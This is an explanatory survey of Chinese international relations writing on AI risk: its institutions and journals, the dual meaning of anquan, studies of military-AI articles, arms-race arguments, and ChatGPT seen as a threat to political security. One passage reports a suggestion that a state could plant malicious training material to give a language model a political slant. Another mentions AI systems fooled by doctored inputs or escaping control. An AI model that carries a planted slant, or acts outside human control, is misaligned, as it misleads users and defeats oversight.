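# How Chinese international relations scholarship frames AI risk and security

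## Who writes about AI in Chinese international relations, and in what terms

Chinese international relations scholarship on artificial intelligence includes academic and policy writing, most of it in Chinese, about how AI affects war, nuclear deterrence, political order and the distribution of power among states. It grew quickly from the late 2010s. Its authors work in university departments, military academies, and research institutes that belong to ministries or city governments. Some also advise officials or meet foreign experts in unofficial talks. Few are computer scientists, and they usually begin with the rivalry between China and the United States and discuss the behaviour of AI systems later, if at all.

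An early landmark is Fu Ying's 2019 article in *国际政治科学* (Quarterly Journal of International Politics), a Tsinghua University journal. Its title means "A Preliminary Analysis of AI's Influence on International Relations". According to the biographical note in her later essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, a former ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, and the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

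Her thesis is that AI will affect the international order by influencing the "international configuration" and norms, according to the one-sentence abstract of Tsinghua CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), which appears to be the English version. Configuration (格局, *geju*) is the ordinary Chinese term for how much power each major state holds relative to the others, and norms are the rules that states come to accept. Later authors picked up the configuration half of the argument in particular. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite her for the view that AI will shift the economic and military balance between countries and may even start a new round of great powers rising and falling.

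A Stanley Center paper (2020) by writers from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quotes Fu as confining the discussion to the AI technologies at hand. In November 2019 she told a Beijing forum, on a panel with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that superintelligence was still far off; she published the talk in English as *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019). Her concern was politics, and in the Chinese text, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, Fu (2020) insists that China and the United States have to settle whether they mean to coordinate or confront each other before anyone discusses how to face new technology. She recalls that Washington and Moscow went through repeated crises, some of which could have destroyed humanity, before they agreed on any restraint, and she asks whether the world now needs a bigger crisis to find the right path. A good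 deal of later work also holds that how dangerous AI becomes depends first on how the two governments get along.

### Institutions and journals

Four universities are the most important in this field. Tang Shiqi, Pang Xun and Wang Dong teach at Peking University's School of International Studies. Tang and Pang write on theory, and Wang has written on warfare. At Tsinghua University, much of the work comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi are based. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, has been writing on AI and nuclear stability since at least 2019. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in a school that combines international relations with public administration.

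A university affiliation does not imply much distance from government. Fudan's Institute of International Studies has a web page for Cai's chapter *The Shaping of Strategic Stability by Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for a Swedish peace research institute. The page's banner describes the Fudan institute as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the Foreign Ministry.

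The think tanks are closer still to the state. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) belong, by most outside accounts, to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) belongs to the Foreign Ministry. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers to the State Council, the national cabinet, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) to the Shanghai city government. The Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology come under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Staff at these military institutions also publish in civilian outlets. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, of the National University of Defense Technology, on AI in Sino-American relations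 and on drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Most of these institutions run a journal, and a few other universities do as well.

| Publisher | Parent body | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Ministry of Education | 国际政治研究 (Journal of International Studies) |
| Tsinghua University | Ministry of Education | 国际政治科学 (Quarterly Journal of International Politics) |
| CASS | State Council | 世界经济与政治 (World Economics and Politics) |
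| CICIR | Ministry of State Security, by most accounts | 现代国际关系 (Contemporary International Relations) |
| CIIS | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 国际问题研究 (International Studies) |
| SIIS | Shanghai city government | 国际展望 (Global Review) |
| University of International Relations, Beijing | Ministry of Education | 国际安全研究 (Journal of International Security Studies) |
| Shanghai International Studies University | Ministry of Education | 国际观察 (International Review) |

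The table makes the field look more compartmentalised than it is. Feng and Chen, a Fudan professor and a CICIR researcher, co-wrote *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来*, an article on the new military revolution. The topic also became prominent in the discipline early. Renmin University in Beijing publishes *国际政治*, a monthly that reprints selected articles on international politics, and its editors opened a 2020 issue with Huang Zhong's piece on AI and the next ten years of international relations.

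### Money, review and political limits

State grants fund much of this work. The National Social Science Fund, the main national funder for these disciplines, supported Zhu and colleagues. It also supported Su and Jia (2025), whose *跨越核技术类比陷阱* criticizes treating AI like nuclear technology, and Cai, whose *超越“修昔底德陷阱”* examines whether AI makes war between a rising and an established power more likely. Liu and Li (2024) studied American military strategy in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* with Education Ministry money for a project on "modernizing the national security system and its capabilities". Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, had a Shanghai city grant to study AI in American nuclear forces. This funding doesn't prove that funders dictated conclusions, but it helps explain why so many of the articles end with advice to China.

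Peer review at Chinese international relations journals looks much as it does elsewhere. Contributors to Peking University's journal thank its anonymous reviewers and add the stock phrase 文责自负, meaning that they alone are responsible for the text. But every Chinese periodical must have a supervising authority above its editors, as well as a publisher. The masthead of the Renmin monthly lists the Ministry of Education as its supervising authority.

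It is harder to establish how far politics shapes what gets published, because rejected or softened manuscripts leave no public trace. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) contains the charge that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and political scientists are probably constrained too. Zhu and colleagues judge American promises to keep AI out of nuclear command to be weak signals because the US Air Force is putting AI into the F-35 and the nuclear-capable B-2. They do not examine any Chinese weapons in the same way. Self-censorship could explain that, but so could the fact that the Pentagon publishes far more than the Chinese military does.

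Scholars have more freedom to criticize in the abstract than to criticize Chinese policy. In *人工智能与国际关系学*, published in a leading Beijing journal, Tang and Pang (2025) accuse their whole discipline of forgetting human beings and of lending respectability to immoral acts by states. They name no Chinese policy.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or freedom from accidents, and security, or protection against someone hostile. English speakers usually distinguish the two, so translators into English have to choose between them.

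The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "security" or "safety", depending on the context. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) uses the phrase 发展和安全并重, which the official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". *Anquan* here is a state goal paired with economic growth, and "safety" would make it sound like product testing. At the Paris AI summit, someone asked Fu Ying 中国人怎么看AI安全问题 ("how Chinese people see the question of AI *anquan*"), according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Her centre titled the English version *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. "Safety" is the right translation there because her panel was about the science of making AI systems safe, whereas "security" would suggest hacking and espionage to an English reader.

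Sometimes both translations of 安全, "safety" and "security", appear on one page. *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has "Ensure Safety" in its headline and balances development with "security" a few lines later. A Chinese standard for chatbots carries its drafters' English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, used "safety" in most places. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) warned that the focus might be narrowing dangerously. The Chinese translation of the old name, 人工智能安全研究所, would also fit the new one.

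Chinese authors can draw the distinction by adding a qualifier. Zhu and colleagues use "technical *anquan*" when discussing weapons that fail outside the conditions they were trained for, and "national *anquan*" when discussing the fear of a rival. Without a qualifier, readers have to infer the meaning from context, and a writer can switch between the two senses without noticing.

Official use of *anquan* adds a third element, political control, which neither "safety" nor "security" suggests. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, that the technical standards for Chinese chatbots aim, among other things, to stop them giving politically undesirable answers. A chatbot that gives such an answer about the Party therefore has an *anquan* problem. The China Media Project, a critic of this practice, says it makes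 key parts of the Chinese approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

### National security as a system

The practice follows from the "holistic national security" concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping introduced in 2014. This doctrine joins political, military, economic, technological and other kinds of security in one system, with political security at the base. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a European glossary of Chinese political terms, describes the doctrine's main goal as protecting the Party's rule against threats at home and abroad. It also notes that 国家安全 means both "national security" and "state security", so the Chinese term does not separate the country's safety from the regime's. Under this doctrine, a shortage of advanced chips, a chatbot's answer about history and an autonomous weapon are all matters of national security, so a scholar can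 discuss them in one article without explaining why they belong together.

Non-traditional security (非传统安全) is an older and looser label for threats other than war between states, such as terrorism, pandemics or technological accidents. AI fits the label awkwardly because it is a weapon as well as a source of accidents. The label is still the first keyword of three articles in Peking University's journal, by Su and Jia, Tang and Pang, and Jia and Wang (2020). The last of these, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, is about how AI changes warfare.

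Chinese scholars took the analytical term "securitization" from the Copenhagen School, a group of European theorists. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues proposed that an issue becomes a security threat when someone with authority presents it as a matter of survival and an audience accepts this. Exceptional measures then become acceptable, such as secrecy, emergency powers and spending outside the usual rules. The theorists studied the effects of calling something a threat, without assuming that the threat was false, and they generally thought that ordinary politics handled most problems better.

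The Chinese word for securitization is 安全化, literally "*anquan*-ization", and scholars use it as a warning. Su and Jia argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons securitizes it too quickly. Their example is the dispute over whether companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek should release their models openly. Once people see a model as a strategic weapon, they say, releasing it openly looks like arming the enemy, and the technology loses many developers who would have improved it. This argument is in some tension with a doctrine that already treats nearly everything as a security matter, but Su and Jia criticize only the nuclear analogy.

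### AI safety in Western writing

The central worry in Western AI safety discourse is that companies may build systems more capable than people in most domains before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what people want. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave this worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, both of whom Tang and Pang cite, brought it to a wider public a few years later. A technical field now works on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), on reading what happens inside models, and on testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments took up the issue with the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and a series of AI safety institutes. Su and Jia report that Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report, wants states to control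 the most capable models much as they control nuclear technology. People in the field disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is, and critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. But the debate is mostly about AI systems and the companies that build them, and it treats states as regulators, or as rivals whose race tempts everyone to cut corners.

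In China, scientists took up this way of thinking before diplomats did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. They say Fu Ying later helped bring it into policy, along with Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. All three have prominent places in CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In 2019 Fu had set superintelligence aside as remote, but on a panel with Bengio in Paris in 2025, she said that China was paying close attention to the debate on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that its scientists broadly agreed with their foreign peers on AI safety.

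### How the articles argue

The typical article is a conceptual essay in which the author takes a theory of international politics, considers how AI affects each part of it, and ends with advice. Jia and Wang, for example, divide a modern fighting force into units, structure and process. They argue that AI makes units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets them form decentralised networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They conclude that AI strengthens the conventional deterrent of great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact. Their reasoning is orderly and entirely qualitative, so a reader who doubts a step has no data to check it against.

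Typologies are just as common. An English-language essay from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) sorts AI's effects on international relations by stage of technology, beginning with "narrow" AI, which handles only particular tasks. Zhu and colleagues sort the debate into four positions: that AI drives arms races, that it makes crises harder to control, that it deepens great-power rivalry, and that its dangers are overrated because armed forces will be slow to trust it. Other authors use published strategies to compare national policies, especially American ones.

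Fieldwork is rare. Zhu and colleagues support the claim that military bureaucracy slows AI down with an American commission's description of American procedure, in which filing an application takes two weeks, winning approval takes six months of sharing data, and getting consent from other offices takes another six months to a year. They write that the two sides of the debate on strategic stability are unlikely to agree, because most participants argue from security theory and lack empirical research. Six of the first 26 entries in their bibliography are by Chinese authors. Scholars in this field engage constantly with Western security studies, and much less with Western work on AI alignment.

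A few scholars have done quantitative work. Pang Xun re-analysed a quantitative project on forecasting political unrest before co-writing an essay on human nature. Zeng Jinghan's content analysis of 140 articles on military AI is a rare attempt to count the arguments made in the field.

### From article to policy

Foreign analysts often read these texts for clues to what Beijing will do, and Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, thinks they can find some. He says "state-adjacent experts" follow a standard form in which they describe a technology's features, assess its benefits and risks, and then recommend what the authorities should do.

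Chinese texts on AI differ in how much official weight they carry. Creemers and Arcesati commented on four documents: a white paper from a research institution of the industry ministry, a text by a vice minister of science, the record of a State Council meeting, and a journal article by a professor of journalism and a master's student. The first three carry official weight, while the article is evidence of what two academics believed and a security journal was willing to print. Arcesati took from the article a hint that China might court developing countries by sharing AI models and training, but she could also point to Chinese companies already building digital networks in those countries. An article is very useful when read alongside such evidence of what the state is doing.

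On its own, this scholarship shows only which subjects attract grants, what vocabulary is safe, and how much disagreement editors will tolerate. Editors evidently tolerate quite a lot on nuclear weapons, since Ding and Jiang reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Jia and Wang and warn that American military AI raises the risk of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Neither pair speaks for the government. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of SIIS, their own institute. Ding and Jiang urge China to improve its capacity for AI-enabled warfare while promoting global rules for it, but this recommendation is not evidence of what the military has already built.

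How scholars write about cooperation also depends on the intended reader. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, wrote for an American magazine about the track-two meetings (unofficial talks between experts who may advise their governments) that CISS and the Brookings Institution had begun the year before. Zhu Rongsheng argued for such meetings in 2024 in China-US Focus, an English-language site. Writing of this kind is partly meant to advance the dialogue it describes, and it tends to be warmer about cooperation than articles for a domestic journal, where the same authors may dwell on American hostility.

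Proposals in journals occasionally appear later in diplomacy. In a manuscript submitted in April 2022, Zhu and colleagues suggested that China and the United States might both agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The article shows that the idea was respectable at Tsinghua more than two years earlier, but not that the leaders got it from there. American officials had also been pressing for the same commitment.

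## What 140 Chinese articles on military AI show

Most accounts of Chinese thinking on military AI quote a handful of articles, so readers cannot tell how typical those articles are. Zeng Jinghan (2025) addressed this problem in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* by reading every article that matched a fixed search rule. He searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, for titles containing both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military"). This included titles that use the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, because it contains 智能. He found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling over 800,000 characters.

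Zeng reviewed every article and ran them all through Weiciyun, a Chinese program that counts words and finds which ones appear next to each other. The counts show which countries the articles cover, but any claim about tone depends on his reading.

The earliest article, from 1988, is about software to support military decisions. In it, Qian Xiaojiang noted how fast such systems were developing in the United States and wanted China to feel some urgency. Very few articles followed until 2015 and 2016, when the number began to climb. Zeng connects the rise with two American events. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping the American military lead through new technology, and Chinese strategists saw AI as its core. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The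 most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what an army could do with the same methods.

The timing fits, but Chinese military policy also changed in those years. Xi Jinping began a large reorganisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2015, and in 2017 he told it to speed up "intelligentization" (智能化), the official word for bringing AI into warfare. That gave military authors a strong reason to write about the subject. Zeng also has no baseline, such as the growth of Chinese writing on AI in general, so his chart cannot separate the effect of an American shock from that of Xi's order or a worldwide boom in the technology.

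By his count, 90 of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other foreign countries combined. Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel appear far less often. This must be partly because American strategy papers are so easy to obtain, since "the US publishes" and "the US proposes" are among the most common phrases around the country's name.

### Catching up, or overtaking

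Zeng found that these authors mostly see China as behind. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defense University, gave the fullest explanation of the urgency. He argued that an army can catch up in mechanization by buying new equipment, and in informatization (connecting its forces through computer networks) with enough time and scale, but that it may never catch up in AI because a war could come first. Some authors wrote that China also trailed Russia and Israel in putting AI to practical use.

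Meanwhile, American politicians and journalists were warning that China was winning the AI race or had already won it. Each side used the other's supposed lead to argue for more effort at home.

Kania (2020) found the same worry about falling behind in China's 2019 defence white paper, which warned of "technology surprise" and a widening generation gap in military technology. She also notes that Chinese military writers often call the US armed forces the "powerful adversary" (强敌).

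Zeng says the Chinese discussion is about catching up rather than overtaking, but he probably makes the distinction too sharply. Bresnick (2024) read Chinese defence articles from 2020 to 2022 for the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found a widespread belief that AI could let the PLA leapfrog the United States. The usual phrase is "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车), as a driver passes a faster car on a bend. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a rare opportunity to do this. The two ideas go together easily because an engineer can make a good case for funding by saying that China is behind and that this is its best chance to get ahead.

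The articles in Zeng's sample overwhelmingly call for urgent action, and he found caution rare. He picks out Li Hao and Du Yanbo as the exceptions. Writing in *Military Digest* in 2022, they complained that colleagues were building military theory on a vague idea of AI and a great deal of imagination. They warned that rushing the technology into the PLA could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

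### Doubts the title search missed

The sample would be expected to lean that way, since its authors are mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at military institutes, universities and companies. Zeng himself says that such discussions tend to attract people who believe in AI's potential. The search rule also excludes articles whose titles mention war, weapons or deterrence but don't include the word "military". It therefore excludes Jia and Wang's optimistic article on warfare, though including it would not have changed the tone much.

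Bresnick searched the same database with different terms, looking in titles and abstracts for AI or machine learning paired with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability" (the condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first). After discarding irrelevant results, he had 130 articles from just three years, almost as many as Zeng had from thirty-five. He focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Twenty of these came from PLA authors, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities, with the rest mostly unidentified. So his authors were largely the same kinds of people as Zeng's, writing in the last years of the period Zeng covered.

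Chinese researchers described many problems with data, equipment and testing. Researchers from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data is still on paper and seldom digitized. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so there is little combat data to train AI on, and exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Other researchers described second-rate sensors, drones that lose contact with their operators under jamming, and a lack of common technical standards. Several pointed out that no test programme can cover every situation an autonomous weapon might meet.

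Many also doubted that commanders could trust the systems. They wrote that AI cannot explain its recommendations, that an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs, and that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. Most of the writers Bresnick cites expected emerging technologies to damage strategic stability. Military authors shared these fears. An essay in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, quotes PLA-affiliated experts warning that autonomous systems could push the two sides of a crisis towards "infinite escalation".

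Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so his selection leans the opposite way from Zeng's and cannot show what share of Chinese defence experts have doubts. He also treats recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can harm a career. That is sensible, but it may lead him to count some routine calls for further research as admissions of weakness.

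These two samples contradict each other less than I would expect. The scholars in Bresnick's sample call AI a "double-edged sword" but still want the PLA to have it. When a system is unreliable, they usually propose improving it, and Bresnick notes only "at least one" who explicitly urges caution in using military AI. Doubt about whether the technology works seems common in this literature, while opposition to adopting it quickly, as in Li and Du, is rare.

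### What changed after 2022

Zeng's article came out in March 2025, but his sample stops at the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which he treats elsewhere as a threat to political and ideological security. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, is a good source for the later period. It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press.

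The articles' main subject is the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen it. Many of the obstacles Bresnick identified remained, above all the shortage of realistic data. Newer concerns included language models that generate false information, officers who know too little about AI to question it, and "information cocoons" in which a commander sees only the options the software has selected. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions, but no evidence of concrete applications.

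Wang and colleagues also found very little about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI that acts outside human control. The contrast with Bresnick's results more likely reflects the choice of journals than a collapse of concern within two years. The 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Acta Armamentarii* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, and none is an international relations journal. The team could read only the abstracts of some articles. Wang and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the limited coverage, including lack of interest, secrecy, and a belief that such problems belong to researchers outside the military.

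The tone may be shifting from catching up to greater confidence. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of opening a new generation gap between the PLA and the forces of developed countries, the reverse of the gap that the 2019 white paper raised as a concern. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January, and Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* describes the shock to analysts who had assumed a clear American lead. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

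Purchasing records help show how seriously to take the articles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the military was seeking AI-enabled capabilities in all domains. The PLA was also still looking for advanced chips designed in the United States, so the old sense of dependence had a practical basis. Requests for proposals are better evidence than essays of what the PLA wants, though they do not show that anyone delivered a working system.

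### International relations journals and the arms race

Scholars in international relations journals focus more on how the same weapons could cause problems between states. Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article in *Global Review* is about military AI and global strategic stability. Yuan cites it when describing Chinese concerns that AI leaves less time for decisions and that neither side can predict what the other's opaque systems will do.

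Many engineers in Zeng's sample see American programmes as something to learn from, while Ding and Jiang, writing in *Global Review* in 2025, see them as a danger. Ding and Jiang share the engineers' hope that better chips and algorithms will let China overtake the United States at a technological turning point. They also propose global rules and cooperation with Washington, which an engineering journal would probably leave out.

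The alarm about military AI extends to Russia as well as the United States. In *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响*, published in an area-studies journal, Wu Qiong (2025) argues that Russian military AI feeds an arms race with NATO and raises the risk of accidental war. Wu also fears that governments will come to treat war as a first choice rather than a last resort, and that it will be harder to say who is responsible for starting one. These few articles suggest a difference in subject more than in policy, but a proper answer would require applying Zeng's method to the international relations journals and counting words such as "escalation" and "accident".

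These journals' clearest contribution is an action-reaction account of the AI race, in which each country arms because the other does. In Zeng's general version, fear of losing leads a state to cut short a weapon's testing and deploy it early. If this appears to succeed, rivals do the same, and the early advantage shrinks while everyone is left with less reliable weapons.

Ding and Jiang describe a one-way process in which America presses ahead and China is forced to respond. They also explain why AI could make such a spiral worse. Governments arm against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. The usual remedies are to show that one's intentions are defensive and to let the other side inspect one's weapons, but both are difficult with AI. The same drone can scout or attack, and the important part of a system may be software that runs in an ordinary data centre and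 changes every few months. Ding and Jiang present this as a lack of American transparency, but their reasons apply equally to Chinese systems.

*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) is more even-handed. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, thinks that both countries could "win the race but lose security". He also thinks that each wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour, so he rejects the standard label of a security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe end up frightening each other. If he is right, reassurance will not be enough, because each side's suspicion of the other is partly correct. This is a notable concession on China-US Focus, where authors are usually warmer about cooperation.

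### Whether American practice shapes Chinese norms

Chinese strategists study American policy and often copy it, so Zeng concludes that good American rules for military AI could spread to China. His examples are keeping humans in control of nuclear command and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks Washington should worry less about losing its lead and more about setting a good example.

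He draws a conclusion about rules from evidence about technology and strategy. His best example of copying is China's 2017 national AI plan, which some foreign analysts found very close to the previous year's American strategy papers. He does not report how often the 140 articles discuss American legal reviews, testing requirements or limits on autonomy.

Bresnick provides a little of the missing evidence. Some of the Chinese writers he reviewed noted that the US military had delayed expanding its unmanned forces while it worked on making different systems operate together, and used this to argue for common standards in China. The American example influenced their views on how to build weapons well, but we learn little from this about whether American restraint would persuade the PLA to give up something useful.

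The official Chinese and American positions are partly similar. Qi compares China's statements with a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and with an American declaration on responsible military AI. Both governments speak of responsibility and human control, as Zeng would predict. But Beijing also wants states to write the rules through the United Nations, a preference it did not take from the Pentagon directive. Zhu and colleagues doubt that any one country's approach will prevail soon. They see norms developing along several routes at once, with governments and other actors influencing each other.

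Wang and colleagues report that when Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI in 2025, an official PLA social media account condemned the decision and warned against "opening Pandora's box". A year later, however, *PLA Daily* cited the use of AI in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster, according to Liu in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.

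On this evidence, China copies what works for the United States in war more readily than it copies American restraint. Zeng's case would be much stronger if the United States gave up a useful capability and PLA authors then cited that as a reason for China to do the same. It would be weaker if China accepted a limit that the United States had refused, or kept one after the United States had dropped it.

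## ChatGPT as a threat to political and ideological security

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months Chinese scholars were treating it as a national security question. They worried mainly about who had shaped its answers, and about what would happen to a government's authority once a machine could write convincing text on any subject at almost no cost. The possibility that it would escape human control concerned them less. Their main concerns fit an existing category, "political security" (政治安全), which is the base of the holistic national security doctrine.

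### The worry before the chatbot

Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, published *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* in a December 2022 journal issue, too early to mention ChatGPT. They discuss the political dangers of recommendation algorithms, automated social media accounts and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). They use a definition from a textbook, under which a country has political security when other states cannot interfere with or damage its sovereignty, territory, regime, political system or ideology, and when its society is stable and its regime firmly established.

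Zhang and Xu argue that countries that lead in AI can spy on others and push political agendas through the networks they dominate, and they cite Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. They also assert that these countries put back doors in their AI products, but give no example.

Their less familiar argument concerns domestic platforms. Professional editors used to decide which news reached the public, but algorithms now make many of these choices by predicting what each user will click on. People click on sex, violence and gossip, so platforms supply more of it, and official political messages get less attention. Users also end up in "information cocoons" (信息茧房) of content they already like, and some drift away from the official ideology without any foreign attack on it. On this account, a Chinese company seeking advertising revenue can also endanger political security.

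Zhang and Xu's evidence is weaker than their theory. They cite a 2018 survey in which nearly 19% of Americans said they would not vote in the midterm elections because they feared outsiders would damage the voting system. They infer that AI can change people's political views, although the survey was about tampering with elections. They also cite 30 "deepfake" videos that Reuters found during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. They say most of these showed protests from 2017, so the deception lay largely in the false date.

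Zhang and Xu want the government to counter each stage of manipulation by exposing rumours quickly, because first impressions last, then using facts to reveal foreign media's double standards, and finally offering a more persuasive interpretation of events. They also propose auditing algorithms, summoning and punishing platforms that break the rules, and teaching the public to recognise fakes. But they admit that political risks have real causes in society, and they tell the government to address people's grievances and govern better, which censorship alone would not do.

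### From training data to the regime

Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, then a master's student, applied similar ideas to ChatGPT in 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *A Reshaped World?*, an English translation of their article. The article traces a chatbot's influence from its designers to the political system.

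Huang and Yao's argument begins with "discursive power" (话语性权力), the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an issue. Whoever sets a chatbot's algorithm and content preferences holds this power. Huang and Yao think this power conveys ideology more subtly than earlier contests between states did.

The internet text used to train models is full of prejudice, and developers cannot remove all of it. Huang and Yao mention users who found that ChatGPT played down the contributions of Black women. They then suggest that a country with a dominant position in international data could plant malicious material to give a model a political slant, but they give no example of this. *Anquan* covers both accidental bias and deliberate attacks, so a reader can easily miss the shift from one to the other.

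Huang and Yao expect governments to connect slanted models to automated accounts, creating a new "cyber army" that produces text, images and video smearing other countries. Conversations with a model also reveal a user's interests, way of speaking and perhaps identity, so propaganda could move from "indiscriminate delivery" to "precise and differentiated" messages. Huang and Yao think the same methods could profile foreign leaders from their speeches.

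All this weakens official control of information. The state and the mainstream media are no longer the only ones who can produce believable news, and groups that master the technology will "compete with the state over the right to interpret the truth". Fake videos damage trust in the government, and people can also dismiss real videos as fake. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named this second effect the "liar's dividend".

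The last link is the political system. A public that trusts its government less and is more divided is easier for a hostile state to exploit. Huang and Yao imagine that in wartime AI could pose as witnesses and victims, talking to an enemy's citizens around the clock and spreading war-weariness until those citizens lose the will to resist.

Each link is plausible, but Huang and Yao don't measure any of them. They report no experiment on whether a chatbot persuades people better than a newspaper does, and they don't explain how ChatGPT would reach a large Chinese audience, given that OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China. Their account of official authority also contains a political judgement, because they count it as a danger that generative AI gives individuals a louder voice in public debate.

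Other Chinese authors have made similar arguments. *Political and Social Dynamics, Risks, and Prevention of ChatGPT*, from a Shenzhen University journal, links the chatbot's data flows to national sovereignty, its content to ideological "penetration", and foreign technological dominance to political security. According to the Substack newsletter csloh, Xiao Xi of Jilin University warns that AI propaganda may polarise ideology. The underlying concern is much older than these technologies. In Arcesati and Creemers, Creemers dates the leadership's preoccupation with public opinion to at least 1989.

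Huang and Yao see foreign chatbots as dangerous, but they largely propose that China build and supervise its own. They want China to set up a national AI committee to end the overlap between agencies, share training data, and recruit more researchers from abroad. A government team would review what models produce, and its scores would affect a company's credit rating and taxes. But Huang and Yao warn that strict limits on data would hold Chinese developers back.

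### Fear of falling behind and fear for the regime

This combination of alarm and ambition also predates ChatGPT. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official statements on AI and concluded that the central government was turning it into a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's need to protect itself and growing rivalry among the great powers made the message persuasive.

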